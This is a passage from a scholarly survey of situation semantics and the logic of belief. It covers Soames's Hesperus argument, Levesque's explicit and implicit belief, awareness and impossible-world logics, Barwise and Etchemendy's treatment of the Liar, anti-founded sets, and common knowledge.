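2. Hesperus is Phosphorus, so the two names have the same content. The ancients therefore believed that "Hesperus" referred to Hesperus and "Phosphorus" referred to Hesperus.
3. Every circumstance in which this is true contains something to which both names refer. Adding "and there is something to which both names referred" does not change the set of circumstances, so the ancients believed the longer sentence too.
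4. Therefore the ancients believed that there was something to which both names referred.

But they believed that the names referred to two different things.

Using partial situations does not block step 3. The scene in the hall distinguishes "*p*" from "*p*, and *q* or not *q*" because it contains nothing about the cellar lamp. The words added in step 3 do not introduce a new subject. Any situation that supports these two items already contains something to which both names refer:

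refers to, "Hesperus", Venus; yes
refers to, "Phosphorus", Venus; yes

Barwise and Perry had said that the report "Thales believed that Phosphorus was visible in the evening" was true but misleading. The conclusion in step 4 is harder to defend this way, because it contains no name for the planet that could mislead anyone, and it reports a belief that the ancients would have denied. The states of mind in Chapter 10 do not solve the problem either, because the ancients' two ideas were both anchored to Venus, so every situation that fits their state of mind contains one thing with both names.

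Soames rejects the first assumption. On his view the content of a sentence is a structured proposition, built from the contents of its parts. The longer sentence in step 3 has more parts, so it has a different content, and the ancients need not have believed it. Ripley (2012), in *Structures and circumstances*, argues that sets of circumstances do better than structured propositions over a wide enough range of cases.

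The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that infons look very much like structured propositions, since both are built from things and relations. A situation theorist who holds that people believe infons, not sets of situations, could therefore accept Soames's argument. A situation theorist could also reject the third assumption, as Lindström's minimal theory does. Denying that a name's content is just the thing it refers to helps less, because Soames can restate the argument with variables, or words like "this", in place of names.

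Edelberg (1994), in *Propositions, Circumstances, Objects*, keeps all the assumptions and argues that the conclusion does not follow from them. Suppose "Hesperus" refers to a thing o₁ and "Phosphorus" to a thing o₂, and that the theorist counts these as two things. There are two circumstances:

| | X1 | X2 |
|---|---|---|
| Are o₁ and o₂ identical? | yes | no |
| "Hesperus" refers to | o₁ and o₂ | o₁ only |
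| "Phosphorus" refers to | o₁ and o₂ | o₂ only |

Suppose "Hesperus is Phosphorus" is true in the circumstance the ancients are in, but only one circumstance fits their beliefs, and there the two names refer to different objects. Then step 1 is true of the ancients, and step 4 is false because nothing in the circumstance that fits their beliefs has both names. The argument fails at step 2 because the names have different contents, even though they actually refer to the same object.

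Edelberg gives ordinary examples to support the strange-sounding claim that two things can be identical in only some circumstances. NC-15 and NC-501 are different highways that share a stretch of road in Durham, North Carolina, where a driver can truly say that they are the same road. Edelberg suggests that objects in general can extend over many circumstances and coincide in only some of them. Hesperus and Phosphorus would coincide in every circumstance that modern astronomy allows, but in none that the ancients' theory allows.

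To rule this out, Soames needs a further principle, that things identical in the actual circumstance are a single thing. Edelberg calls this Weak Matching. He does not claim to have refuted it, but thinks there is a good reason to give it up. Soames had allowed impossible circumstances in which Ruth Marcus is Ruth Barcan's sister, to describe John, who mistakenly takes one person for two. Without Weak Matching, a theorist can describe the ancients, who took one planet for two, in the same way.

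Soames answers that a theory of what English sentences mean must give the names their actual referents. A theory that assigns the two names different referents is wrong, because both refer to Venus, and if it assigns them the same referent, the argument succeeds. In his view, Edelberg's example shows only that the conclusion does not follow by logic alone, since logicians let the reference of names vary from one interpretation of a language to another.

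This reply is convincing if we count one planet. Edelberg could say that the count depends on which theory of the sky we adopt, but his defence would then depend on an unusual view of objects and not on partial information, since X1 and X2 both settle whether the two things are identical and which names each has.

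## Belief without logical omniscience, 1984 to 2026

Partial situations did little to explain how the ancients could take one planet for two, but they looked more promising as an account of how someone can know an argument's premises and miss its conclusion. The standard possible-worlds model rules this out because it makes everyone logically omniscient, so that they know everything that follows from what they know. Computer scientists had a practical reason to want a weaker notion of belief. A program has to answer questions from its knowledge base, a stored list of sentences it treats as true, in a reasonable time. If the program counts as believing everything that follows from the list, its beliefs include answers that it might need centuries to compute.

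### Explicit and implicit belief

The computer scientist Levesque (1984), in *A Logic of Implicit and Explicit Belief*, separated what an agent actively holds to be true, its explicit beliefs, from everything that follows from them, its implicit beliefs. The standard model will do for implicit belief. For explicit belief, Levesque borrowed from Barwise and Perry the idea of situations that may leave a question open or answer it both "yes" and "no". Let E be the set of situations that fit what the agent explicitly believes. Then:

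- B*A*, "the agent explicitly believes *A*", is true if and only if *A* is true in every situation in E.
- L*A*, "the agent implicitly believes *A*", is true if and only if *A* is true in every possible world that is compatible with some situation in E.

A possible world here is a situation in which every basic question has exactly one answer. A world is compatible with a situation if it shares all of that situation's answers, so no world is compatible with an incoherent situation. The clause for B resembles the one in Chapter 9 of *Situations and Attitudes*, but Levesque's belief sentences are always either true or false. His language covers only one agent, who has no beliefs about beliefs.

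Suppose that Ann explicitly believes *p* (the hall lamp is lit) and "if *p* then *q*" (if the hall lamp is lit, so is the cellar lamp). In this logic "if *p* then *q*" means "¬*p* or *q*". Let E contain two situations:

| Situation | Hall lamp lit? | Cellar lamp lit? | *p* | ¬*p* or *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| s1 | yes | yes | true | true | true |
| s2 | yes and no | no item | true | true | open |

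Both situations make *p* and "¬*p* or *q*" true, so Ann explicitly believes both. She does not explicitly believe *q*, or even "*q* or ¬*q*", because s2 leaves *q* open. She does believe *q* implicitly, because the only world compatible with a situation in E is w1, where both lamps are lit.

Other inferences are still valid. Ann explicitly believes "*p* or *r*" for any *r*, so her beliefs again extend to baseball players she has never heard of. If she believes "*p*, and *q* or *r*", she also believes "*p* and *q*, or *p* and *r*", and there is no limit to how many such steps she can combine. The logician Heinrich Wansing reports this objection in *A General Possible Worlds Framework for Reasoning about Knowledge and Belief* (1990). Levesque's agent is still a perfect reasoner, but in a weaker logic called first-degree entailment.

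Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1995), in *Reasoning About Knowledge*, prove two results about a similar logic, one concerning gaps and the other contradictions. An agent who knows that every relevant question has an answer knows every tautology about those questions. An agent who knows that no relevant question has two answers concludes *q* whenever she knows *p* and "if *p* then *q*". So gaps alone would not have stopped Ann from drawing the conclusion. She misses it only because she treats as possible a situation in which the hall lamp is both lit and not lit. She explicitly believes that either the hall lamp is both lit and not lit or the cellar lamp is lit.

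That is a strange explanation of an ordinary lapse, because someone who fails to put two thoughts together is not usually imagining a lamp with contradictory properties. Liu, Lakemeyer and Levesque (2004) write in *A Logic of Limited Belief for Reasoning with Disjunctive Information* that most critics of the approach had asked what it means for a sentence to have two truth values.

### What the weaker logic saves

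Deciding whether one sentence of propositional logic follows from another is co-NP-complete, and every known method takes exponential time in the worst case. Explicit belief is easier to compute if the sentences are in conjunctive normal form, meaning that they consist of "or" statements, called clauses, joined by "and". An agent whose explicit beliefs come from a knowledge base in this form believes a further clause only if that clause contains one already in the knowledge base.

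Ann's knowledge base contains the clauses "*p*" and "¬*p* or *q*". To check whether she believes "*p* or *r*", a program looks in the knowledge base for a clause contained in "*p* or *r*". It finds "*p*", so the answer is yes. No clause there is contained in "*q*", so for "*q*" the answer is no. The program only has to compare clauses in pairs, so its running time grows roughly with the number of clauses in the knowledge base times the number in the query.

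Levesque's logic blocks the inference from *p* and "¬*p* or *q*" to *q*, although it is about the easiest inference there is and a program could make it with little computation. Levesque himself, writing with Liu and Lakemeyer, concluded that the logic demands too much reasoning about "or" in some contexts and too little in others. Wansing points out that moving to a weaker logic can even make the computation harder, and that an agent who believes every theorem of intuitionistic logic, the logic of Kripke's stages of information, is still omniscient with respect to that logic.

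### Saying that something is supported here

Lindström found that a small addition to the language undoes much of what partial situations achieve. Let T*A* mean "*A* is supported here", with these rules:

- T*A* is true in a situation if *A* is true there.
- T*A* is false in a situation if *A* is not true there.

A language with weak negation already has this operator, because applying weak negation twice has the same effect as T. In the hall scene, *q* is open, but T*q* is false and ¬T*q* is true.

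Lindström calls a sentence classical if every basic sentence in it has a T in front and the rest consists of "and", "or", strong negation and quantifiers.

1. T*p* is either true or false in every situation, and never both. This holds even in a situation that answers "yes" and "no" to *p*, where T*p* is simply true.
2. If *A* has exactly one of the two values in a situation, so does ¬*A*. If *A* and *B* each have exactly one, so do "*A* and *B*" and "*A* or *B*".
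3. Therefore every classical sentence has exactly one truth value in every situation, and follows the same rules as in a possible world.
4. A classical sentence that is provable in ordinary logic is therefore true in every situation. Since an agent believes whatever is true in all the situations that her beliefs do not exclude, she believes it.
5. If "if *A* then *B*" is provable and both sentences are classical, every situation that makes *A* true makes *B* true. An agent who believes *A* therefore believes *B*.

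Levesque's clause for B has the same form, so his logic would have the same problem. Suppose Ann explicitly believes T*p* and "¬T*p* or T*q*". The contradictory situation s2 no longer blocks the inference to T*q*, because T*p* is true there and not false, and T*q* is false, which makes "¬T*p* or T*q*" false. E therefore cannot contain s2, and Ann has to believe T*q*.

Even Lindström's minimal theory, which relates believers directly to propositions, does not avoid the problem of logical omniscience. Provably equivalent classical sentences are true in the same situations and false in the same situations, so they express the same proposition. Anyone who believes a classical sentence whose inconsistency is very hard to prove therefore counts as believing "T*p* and ¬T*p*".

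Partiality therefore prevents omniscience only as long as the language cannot describe the gaps. Lindström suggests that T and weak negation may conflict with the theory's basic idea that falsity in a situation is more than the absence of truth. But it is hard to see why Ann should be unable to think "nothing I can see settles whether the cellar lamp is lit", when the theorist regularly says this about her. One could reserve such remarks for a richer language in which the theorist talks about situations, much as Kripke had to do for the remark that the liar sentence is not true. The mathematics would still work, but Ann's language would be poorer than English.

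Fagin and colleagues add a stronger conditional because "not", "and" and "or" cannot express that a state is coherent. The new conditional is true unless its first half is true and its second half is not. "If *p* then *p*" is therefore true in every state, including contradictory ones, so every agent knows it.

### Awareness

In *Belief, awareness, and limited reasoning*, Fagin and Halpern (1988) stress that logical omniscience has several sources, and they propose several logics. One of these keeps complete worlds but uses only what each world settles about the basic sentences the agent is aware of. If Ann is aware of *p* but not of *q*, then w1 contributes only that the hall lamp is lit. The scene in the hall also settles only this, but here the gap comes from Ann's limited awareness. No world makes a sentence both true and false, so an agent who believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*" always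 believes *q*.

Their logic of general awareness is more flexible. It gives each agent, at each world, a set of sentences that the agent is aware of. The set can be any set whatever. Explicit knowledge then has two requirements:

X*A* is true at w if and only if *A* is in the agent's awareness set at w and *A* is true at every world that the agent cannot rule out at w.

If Ann can rule out every world except w1, she knows *q* implicitly, but she does not know it explicitly if *q* is missing from her awareness set. The set can contain "*A* or *B*" without "*B* or *A*". Fagin and colleagues defend this by noting that order can affect the work involved, as it does when someone multiplies 1 × 2 × 3 × 4 × 5 × 6 × 7 × 8 × 9 × 0 from left to right instead of starting with the 0. The awareness set also protects against Lindström's result, because adding T to the language does no harm if the agent's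 set leaves out the sentences that contain it.

Users of the logic decide what "aware" means. Fagin and colleagues mention being familiar with everything a sentence is about, and being able to compute whether it is true within a given time. On the first reading, Elwood, who understands addition and multiplication, is aware of every sentence of elementary arithmetic. Since he knows all the true ones implicitly, he also knows them explicitly, including those that no one has proved. The second reading avoids this, but the awareness set then records the results of Elwood's reasoning without describing how he reasons.

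If explicit knowledge is implicit knowledge plus awareness, then assuming that anyone aware of a sentence is aware of its parts can bring back part of the problem of logical omniscience. Suppose Ann explicitly knows *p* and "if *p* then *q*". She is aware of *q*, because it is part of the second sentence, and she knows it implicitly, because it follows from what she knows. So she knows *q* explicitly, and her explicit knowledge is again closed under this kind of inference. Giordani's *A suitable semantics for implicit and explicit belief* drops the corresponding account of explicit belief and develops a different semantics.

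Economists use awareness for a narrower purpose, which Schipper explains in *Awareness* (2014) as modeling people who reason perfectly well but have never thought of something. Salvatore Modica and Aldo Rustichini proposed in 1994 that a person is aware of *A* if she knows *A* or knows that she does not know it. In a model that satisfies the Euclidean condition, everyone knows what they do not know, so everyone is aware of everything. Such a model can represent Ann, who knows that she does not know about the cellar lamp, but not a visitor who has no idea that the house has a cellar.

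In Schipper's main example, a firm's shares are worth $100 each. The owner knows of a possible lawsuit that would reduce their value by $20, and the buyer knows of a possible innovation that would raise it by $20. Neither has thought of the possibility the other knows about. The model has four states, one for each combination of lawsuit or no lawsuit and innovation or no innovation, and neither person can rule out any of them. The owner's awareness set contains only sentences about the lawsuit, and the buyer's contains only sentences about the innovation. At $100 a share, the owner therefore sees a chance to avoid a loss and the buyer sees a chance of a gain, although neither has observed anything the other has not. Economists ask whether the two could still trade once each wonders why the other is willing to.

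The four states mention both the lawsuit and the innovation, so neither the owner nor the buyer could have listed them. Schipper says the states in these models are best understood as an outside analyst's description.

### Beliefs in separate clusters

Fagin and Halpern's third approach, local reasoning, gives an agent several sets of worlds instead of one, and uses neither contradictory situations nor awareness sets. An agent believes *A* if *A* is true in every world of at least one set. Fagin and colleagues compare the agent to a society of minds. They mention a politician who believes in a balanced budget in one frame of mind and in much higher spending in another, and physicists who work with both quantum theory and general relativity while suspecting that the two are incompatible.

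Suppose that Ann has two clusters of beliefs, one from looking at the lamp and one from something the electrician told her last year:

| Cluster | Worlds | *p* | If *p* then *q* | *q* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What she sees | w1, w2 | true in all | false in w2 | false in w2 |
| What the electrician said | w1, w3, w4 | false in w3 and w4 | true in all | false in w4 |

She believes *p* and "if *p* then *q*", but *q* is not true throughout either cluster. She believes *q* only implicitly, because implicit belief in this logic depends on the worlds that all the clusters share, here w1 alone. Combining these two beliefs has the same effect as Ann and Ben pooling their information. This seems a much better description of the lapse than Levesque's, and it uses only ordinary worlds.

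Clusters also allow contradictory beliefs. If one contains only worlds where the hall lamp is lit and another only worlds where it is dark, Ann believes *p* and believes ¬*p*. She does not believe "*p* and ¬*p*", because it is true in neither cluster.

Within a cluster, however, she is still logically omniscient. If she holds all the axioms of a theory in one frame of mind, she has all its theorems too. The approach works for people who fail to connect what they know, but not for Elwood, who has all his premises in front of him and still has to work hard to see what follows.

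### Worlds where logic fails

Hintikka had defended another remedy in 1975, "impossible possible worlds", and the Finnish logician Veikko Rantala later gave them a general form. A Rantala model adds non-normal worlds to an ordinary Kripke model. At the normal worlds "not", "and" and "or" follow the usual rules. At a non-normal world the theorist assigns a truth value to each sentence separately, so "*p* and *q*" can be true there while *p* is false. An agent at a normal world knows *A* if *A* is true at every world she cannot rule out, whether normal or not. Rantala's non-normal worlds can suspend the usual rules for any sentence, whereas Kripke's, from 1965, did so only for sentences beginning with "necessarily".

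If Ann knows *p* and "if *p* then *q*" but not *q*, the theorist describes her by adding one world where *p* and "if *p* then *q*" are true and *q* is false. The theorist can describe any other pattern of knowledge and ignorance just as easily, as long as everything she knows is true.

Wansing proved that for every model of awareness, general awareness or local reasoning, and every model of Levesque's logic that contains at least one possible world, there is a Rantala model that makes exactly the same sentences valid. In Levesque's case, the situations that are not possible worlds become the non-normal worlds. For general awareness, the Rantala model has an extra non-normal world for each awareness set. Exactly the sentences in the set are true there, and the agent cannot rule that world out. She therefore knows a sentence if it is in the set and true in all the ordinary worlds she cannot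 rule out, which is the definition of explicit knowledge. For local reasoning, the Rantala model has an extra world where the true sentences are exactly those that the agent explicitly believes.

Fagin and colleagues state that awareness models can represent any model with impossible worlds, and vice versa.

These results are less surprising than they sound, since in the last construction the theorist writes the agent's beliefs into a new world. Models with impossible worlds can match the others because they exclude almost nothing. Halpern had complained that nobody had motivated impossible worlds very well. Wansing replies that there is nothing mysterious about an agent who cannot rule out an inconsistent state of affairs, since a database may contain a sentence and its negation without anyone noticing. He also doubts that there is a general logic of knowledge and belief. He treats "knows"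 as an ordinary descriptive word, and thinks a theorist who wants an agent to reason in some regular way should state that as an extra condition on the model. This is a reasonable position, but it leaves open which conditions hold for people or programs.

### Levels of belief

Later work in computer science has tried to specify how much reasoning an agent does. Lakemeyer and Levesque (2026), in *A Logic of Limited Belief with Introspection Based on Possible Worlds*, extend a logic they published in 2020. In its worlds, each basic sentence is true, false or both. Levesque's 1984 logic also allowed a sentence to be neither true nor false, but this one does not. As a result, every tautology of propositional logic is true in every world, so the agent believes all of them from the start.

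The limits concern what the agent infers from its knowledge base. Suppose that all Ann believes is *p* and "if *p* then *q*". Five worlds fit:

| Hall lamp lit | Cellar lamp lit | Level 0 | Level 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| true | true | kept | kept |
| true | both | kept | kept |
| both | true | kept | kept |
| both | both | kept | kept |
| both | false | kept | discarded |

At level 0, Ann believes whatever all five worlds support. The last world does not support *q*, so she does not believe *q*. To get to level 1, the theorist discards worlds that depend on a contradiction. The last world is one of these, because it excludes *q* and no world in the set excludes *q* without giving *p* the value "both". The remaining four worlds all support *q*, so Ann believes *q* at level 1.

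Each level corresponds to one round of resolution, a standard rule of automated reasoning that combines two clauses, such as "*p*" and "¬*p* or *q*", into a third, "*q*". A fact and a chain of seven conditionals, eight premises in all, take three rounds, because each round can double the length of the chain that a clause spans. The agent believes only what follows from the knowledge base, and it believes each consequence from some level upward. At a fixed level, answering a question takes time polynomial in the size of the knowledge base, provided that the question and the individual sentences stay small.

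The 2026 version adds beliefs about the agent's own beliefs. At level 0 Ann believes that she does not believe *q* at level 0. She has no belief about whether she would believe it at level 1, since she could find out only by doing the reasoning. In a version from 2013, an agent at level 0 knew whether it could work something out at level 8, which Lakemeyer and Levesque now consider "much too strong".

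They then consider an agent whose beliefs must be consistent, meaning that they fit at least one ordinary world, where no sentence is both true and false. This requirement brings back full logical reasoning at level 0, even though it seems natural. Suppose that *A* is all the agent believes and that *B* follows from *A*. However many worlds the agent discards by further reasoning, an ordinary world will remain. *A* is true in that world, so *B* is too, and the world does not support ¬*B*. The agent can therefore be certain at level 0 that it will not believe ¬*B* at level 1. It has this certainty only when *B* follows from *A*, so computing what it believes about its own future beliefs is as hard as full logical reasoning. Without the requirement, the computation is manageable again, but the agent can never rule out coming to believe "*p* and ¬*p*". No one has yet found a way to give such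 an agent confidence in its own consistency without making the computation this hard.

It is also unclear how any of these logics applies to a particular person. Depending on the logic, the theorist must choose an awareness set, a division into clusters, a stock of impossible worlds or a level. Rounds of resolution measure the work of a certain kind of program, but people may find one three-round argument obvious and another baffling.

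The 2026 results cover only propositional logic. Lakemeyer and Levesque had dealt with "some" and "every" in 2020, but without beliefs about beliefs. They would like to describe an agent who believes at level 0 only that something has a property, and who can say at level 1 which thing has it. For example, Sarah might see at once that somebody ate her egg, but need a moment's thought to conclude that it was Joe. Whether such beliefs are still tractable to compute is an open question.

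## Infons and whether one situation contains all the others, 1985 to 1991

While computer scientists were using partial situations in their logics of belief, Barwise and a group of colleagues rebuilt the theory those situations came from. They called their general account of situations and information "situation theory" and kept "situation semantics" for its application to language. Barwise collected many of his papers on the subject in *The Situation in Logic* (1989), and the mathematician Keith Devlin gave a long informal introduction in *Logic and Information* (1991). No single version of the theory won general acceptance. Lee's *Situation Theory* (2011) surveys the competing versions, some of which rest on incompatible assumptions.

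### Infons and propositions

In the 1983 book, every basic state had to begin with a region of space and time. In the later theory, an item of information, or infon, consists of a relation, the things that fill the relation's roles, and a polarity. Time and place are ordinary roles, which some relations have and others lack. Ann's item becomes

⟨⟨lit, hall lamp, eight o'clock; yes⟩⟩

Each relation also restricts what can fill its roles. For example, the bitterness of a pineapple cannot fill the role of thief in stealing. An infon may leave some roles empty. "The password is forgotten" corresponds to an infon with a password in one role of "forget" and nothing in the roles for the person, time and place.

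Theorists write s ⊨ σ for "situation s supports infon σ". Reversing an infon's polarity gives its dual. No actual situation supports both an infon and its dual, but many support neither.

An infon by itself is neither true nor false. A proposition is a claim that a particular situation supports a particular infon, and it is always either true or false. The propositions (hall ⊨ ⟨⟨lit, cellar lamp; yes⟩⟩) and (hall ⊨ ⟨⟨lit, cellar lamp; no⟩⟩) are both false, because the hall contains no information about whether the cellar lamp is lit. The hall leaves that question open, but every proposition about the hall is still either true or false.

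Denying the first proposition therefore differs from asserting the second. *Situations and the Liar Paradoxes* (Cardoso 2018) calls these two operations denial and negation. The denial is true, since the hall does not support the item that the cellar lamp is lit. Weak negation played a similar role within the language of the earlier theory, but it did not preserve persistence. A denial is about one fixed situation, so it stays true when someone considers a larger one.

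Sentences with "every" also threatened persistence, since everyone in one room may be asleep while someone in the next room is awake. In Lee's account, Barwise came to accept that some infons are not persistent. Devlin instead attached a fixed set of things to each "every" or "some". If everyone in a given set is asleep in a small situation, they are also asleep in any larger situation that contains it.

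The infon ⟨⟨lit, x; yes⟩⟩ has a parameter, x, which has the same function as a placeholder in the 1983 theory. Abstracting over x gives the property of being lit. Abstracting over a situation in the same way gives a situation type, [s | s ⊨ σ], the type of every situation that supports σ. A proposition is a claim that a situation is of a certain type.

Infons, situations and propositions can fill the roles of an infon. Situation theorists tried to follow what Barwise called an "open-door policy", under which any fact about the theory should be expressible inside it. Kripke had been willing to leave some facts about his language to be expressed in a richer one. To avoid doing the same, situation theorists had to allow infons about whether a proposition is true.

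### Two card games

Barwise and the logician John Etchemendy used these ideas in their 1987 book *The Liar*. They compare two accounts of what a statement claims, which they name after Russell and Austin. King (1994) explains the difference in *Reconciling Austinian and Russellian Accounts of the Liar Paradox*. A Russellian proposition is a claim about the world, and it is true if some set of facts in the world makes it true. In effect, it is the claim that *some* actual situation is of a given type. An Austinian proposition has two parts, a situation and a type, and is true if *that* situation is of that type.

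The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes the book's example. Max is playing cards with Emily and Sophie, while Claire is playing with Dana across town. Someone watching Max's game mistakes Emily for Claire and says, "Claire has the three of clubs." Suppose Claire does have the three of clubs in her own game. On the Russellian account, the onlooker's statement is true by luck. On the Austinian account, the statement is about Max's game, which does not include Claire, so it is false. "Claire does not have the three of clubs" would also be false if said of Max's game.

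A Russellian can instead say that the statement is true and that the onlooker mistakenly believes that the woman at the table is Claire. The example shows how the two accounts differ, but not which one is right. Barwise and Etchemendy prefer the Austinian account mainly for its treatment of the Liar, and that treatment also bears on whether any situation settles everything.

### Is there a situation too large to describe?

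Situation theorists commonly assume that any two actual situations are parts of a third, as the hall and the cellar are parts of the house. This does not imply that one situation contains all the others, just as there is no largest number even though for any two numbers there is a number larger than both.

In 1983 Barwise and Perry left open whether one situation contains all the others. They assumed that for any *set* of abstract situations that correctly describe parts of the world, some actual situation contains them all. So if the actual situations form a set, one of them is the largest. But they wanted a theory that would still work if every set were finite, because human minds are finite. The world may contain infinitely many regions of space and time, and if every set is finite, the actual situations might then be too many to form one. Barwise and Perry allowed readers to assume a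 largest situation, though they had some sympathy with the view that "Reality" is only an idealisation, projected from the limited situations people find themselves in.

In a set theory that allows infinite sets, Lindström's objection about the size of worlds becomes a proof that no situation settles everything. In Cardoso's version, a complete description would have to settle whether each set is finite, so it would be too large to be a set and therefore too large to be a situation.

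The proof applies only to abstract situations, since real situations are not sets. A theorist could therefore accept it and conclude only that set theory is a poor tool for representing the largest real situation. Barwise went further in another paper in the 1989 collection, proposing that set theorists stop treating the universe of sets as a whole seen from outside. Instead, he described a series of universes, each an ordinary object in a larger one.

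### The Liar about a situation

The argument from *The Liar* does not depend on how many things there are. Let s be any actual situation, and let f be the proposition

f = (s ⊨ ⟨⟨true, f; no⟩⟩)

So f is the claim that s supports the item that f is not true. Ann would express such a proposition if she said "This claim is not true" and was speaking about the hall. Following Cardoso's proof, the argument is:

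1. Suppose that f is true. Then s contains the item ⟨⟨true, f; no⟩⟩.
2. Since s is actual, everything in it is correct. So f is not true, which contradicts the supposition.
3. Therefore f is false. It is a fact that f is not true.
4. Suppose that s contains this fact. Then s is just as f claims it to be, so f is true, which contradicts step 3.
5. Therefore s does not contain the fact that f is not true. Since s could be any actual situation, every actual situation leaves out at least one fact.

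The ordinary Liar leads to a contradiction because a person who concludes that the sentence is not true then notices that this is what the sentence claims. Here, the fact that f is not true belongs to the world but not to s, and f is a claim about s, so f remains false.

Adding the missing fact to s gives a larger situation, s₁, which is also actual. The original f is still a false claim about s, and its falsity is now one of the facts in s₁. But a new proposition, f₁, is the corresponding claim about s₁. It is also false, and its falsity is not in s₁. Every such enlargement leaves out another fact. If Barwise and Perry were right that any set of correct situations is part of some actual one, there are too many actual situations to form a set.

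A person who utters the Liar sentence may instead mean it as a denial. Let d be the denial of (s ⊨ ⟨⟨true, d; yes⟩⟩). If d were false, s would contain the item that d is true, and since s is actual, d would be true. So d is true, which means s leaves out the fact that d is true. Cardoso concludes that the Liar sentence is ambiguous between a false proposition and a true one, which would explain why people can argue themselves into either verdict.

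The argument assumes that infons can be about the truth of propositions, as the open-door policy requires, and that for every actual situation there is a proposition like f, which is partly about itself. It also assumes that every proposition is true or false, and that each such truth value is a fact that a situation could contain.

King's quotations show how much depends on this last assumption. On the Russellian account, the Liar is the claim that the world contains the fact that this very claim is not true. The same reasoning shows that the claim is not true and that the world cannot contain the fact that it is not true, so some truths would not be facts in the world. Barwise and Etchemendy found this unacceptable and concluded that what the Russellian calls the world is only part of it. They also proved what they called the Reflection Theorem, according to which one situation can stand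 in for the Russellian's world. A sentence is true on the Russellian account exactly when it is true of that situation on the Austinian account. King extended this match to Russellian propositions that no sentence expresses.

For Barwise and Etchemendy, the world settles everything, but it is not a situation, and "we cannot, in general, make statements about the world as a whole". This limits what any statement can be about, however well informed the speaker. Cardoso adds the more familiar limit that no agent has access to everything, which follows if an agent at some place and time determines each situation and no situation is total.

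The claim that no actual situation contains every fact seems to be about the world as a whole. If it is about a limited situation, it is hard to see how it covers the situations outside that one. If it is about the whole world, such statements are possible after all, and one of them could be a Liar. Cardoso accepts that the theory gives up universality to avoid this new paradox.

*Critical Notice* (1989), a review of *The Liar*, makes a different main objection, that the theory violates "supervenience". This is the principle that the facts that do not involve truth and a claim's meaning together determine whether the claim is true. The Russellian account appears to violate it for a claim whose only content is that it is itself true. Two worlds could agree on every fact that does not involve truth, while only one contains the fact that this claim is true.

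### Keeping a largest situation

Barwise did not require other situation theorists to accept the result. His paper "Notes on Branch Points in Situation Theory" lists choices on which versions of the theory could differ, including whether there is a largest situation. He compared this variety to that of topology, a healthy field of mathematics whose models differ widely. Lee reports that, despite Barwise's argument, situation theorists have mostly taken worlds to be the largest situations. In the philosopher Edward Zalta's version of the theory, for example, a world is a special kind of situation.

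To have a largest situation, a theorist must give up one of the assumptions behind the Liar argument. The easiest way is to limit what infons can be about. In the two-lamp example, the situation that contains "yes" for both lamps contains every other actual situation, and no proposition about truth arises. This is enough for many applications. But like Hintikka's worlds, such a situation settles only the questions in a chosen set, and if a theorist adds questions about which propositions are true, some of them will remain open.

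Allowing infons with empty roles creates a separate obstacle to one situation containing all the others, unrelated to paradox. Suppose the hall lamp is lit at eight and dark at nine. One actual situation then supports ⟨⟨lit, hall lamp; yes⟩⟩ and another supports ⟨⟨lit, hall lamp; no⟩⟩, with no time given in either. A situation that contained both and supported everything they support would be incoherent. Lee makes the point with a machine that changes state, and notes that theorists must give up either persistence or the assumption that any two actual situations are compatible. Filling in the times removes the conflict, but this would not help if some information were irreducibly tied to a point of view, as some later theorists held.

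### Sets that contain themselves

Barwise and Etchemendy represented propositions as sets, and the proposition f has itself as a constituent. Standard set theory rules out such sets, because its axiom of foundation implies that if one takes a member of a set, then a member of that member, and so on, one always reaches an end. Barwise and Perry had met the same obstacle in their 1983 theory when they tried to describe Ann's true beliefs about a situation that included her. A theorist could avoid the difficulty by ruling out circular propositions, but that would also rule out harmless ones, such as "Everything in this paper can be expressed in Portuguese", which is partly about itself and may well be true.

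The logician Peter Aczel developed a set theory that replaces the axiom of foundation with an "anti-foundation" axiom. Any set can be drawn as a dot with an arrow to a dot for each of its members, whose own members are drawn the same way. Under Aczel's axiom, every diagram of dots and arrows also depicts exactly one set, even if the arrows run in a circle. A single dot with an arrow to itself depicts a set Ω whose only member is itself.

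Because the axiom guarantees *exactly* one set for each diagram, theorists can tell when two circular things are the same. In an endless chain of dots, each with one arrow to the next, every dot can be labelled Ω, because Ω's only member is Ω. The axiom allows only one correct labelling, so the chain and the loop depict the same set. Similarly, if Ann and Ben each express a Liar about the hall, both propositions satisfy the equation x = (hall ⊨ ⟨⟨true, x; no⟩⟩). The equation has only one solution, so they have made the same claim. Aczel also proved that replacing the old axiom with the new one introduces no contradiction.

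### What Ann and Ben know together

Circular sets are also useful where there is no paradox. Once the caretaker had shouted that at least one lamp was lit, this was common knowledge between Ann and Ben. Both knew it, each knew that the other knew it, each knew that the other knew that, and so on without end. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy article *Common Knowledge* credits the first full philosophical analysis of the idea to David Lewis's book *Convention* (1969), and the first mathematical one to a 1967 report by Morris Friedell.

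No one acquires an infinite list of beliefs one at a time. If Ann telephones Ben to tell him that the hall lamp is lit, and the line sometimes fails, she needs him to confirm that he heard. He then needs to know that his confirmation arrived. Each call adds one level to the list, so no finite number of calls completes it.

Suppose that Ben instead comes up to the hall, and the two of them stand by the lit lamp in full view of each other. Barwise would describe this by a single situation e, which contains three items:

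lit, hall lamp; yes
sees, Ann, e; yes
sees, Ben, e; yes

In situation e, the lamp is lit, Ann sees e, and Ben sees e. Because e is a constituent of the last two items, a theorist who represents it as a set needs Aczel's anti-foundation axiom. Ann sees e, which includes Ben's seeing e, so Ann sees a situation in which Ben sees a situation in which the lamp is lit. Repeating this step gives the next level, so the three items generate the whole list of levels. The situation can generate them all without settling anything about the cellar.

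Barwise distinguished three accounts of common knowledge:

- the endless list of "I know that you know"
- a circular definition, on which a fact is common knowledge when everyone knows both the fact and that it is common knowledge
- a shared situation, such as e

He argued that no two of them are equivalent, that the circular definition is the best analysis of common knowledge, and that shared situations help to explain how people use it.

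In a Kripke model, however, the list and the circular definition are equivalent. Suppose every statement on the list is true. For each level, Ann knows that everyone has reached it, so this is true in every world she cannot rule out. All the levels therefore hold in each of those worlds, so she knows the list as a whole, as the circular definition requires. The step from knowing each statement to knowing all of them together depends on the rule for K that makes agents logically omniscient. A person with ordinary powers of reasoning might know each statement without ever considering the whole list.

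The inference from the shared situation to the list has a similar weakness. Ann can easily work out that Ben knows that she knows the lamp is lit, but she will not work through a thousand levels. Barwise concluded that the assumptions that make the accounts equivalent are false of knowledge. They are more plausible for the information people have, at least in finite situations, because all the levels are available to Ann in what she sees, even if she never works them out.

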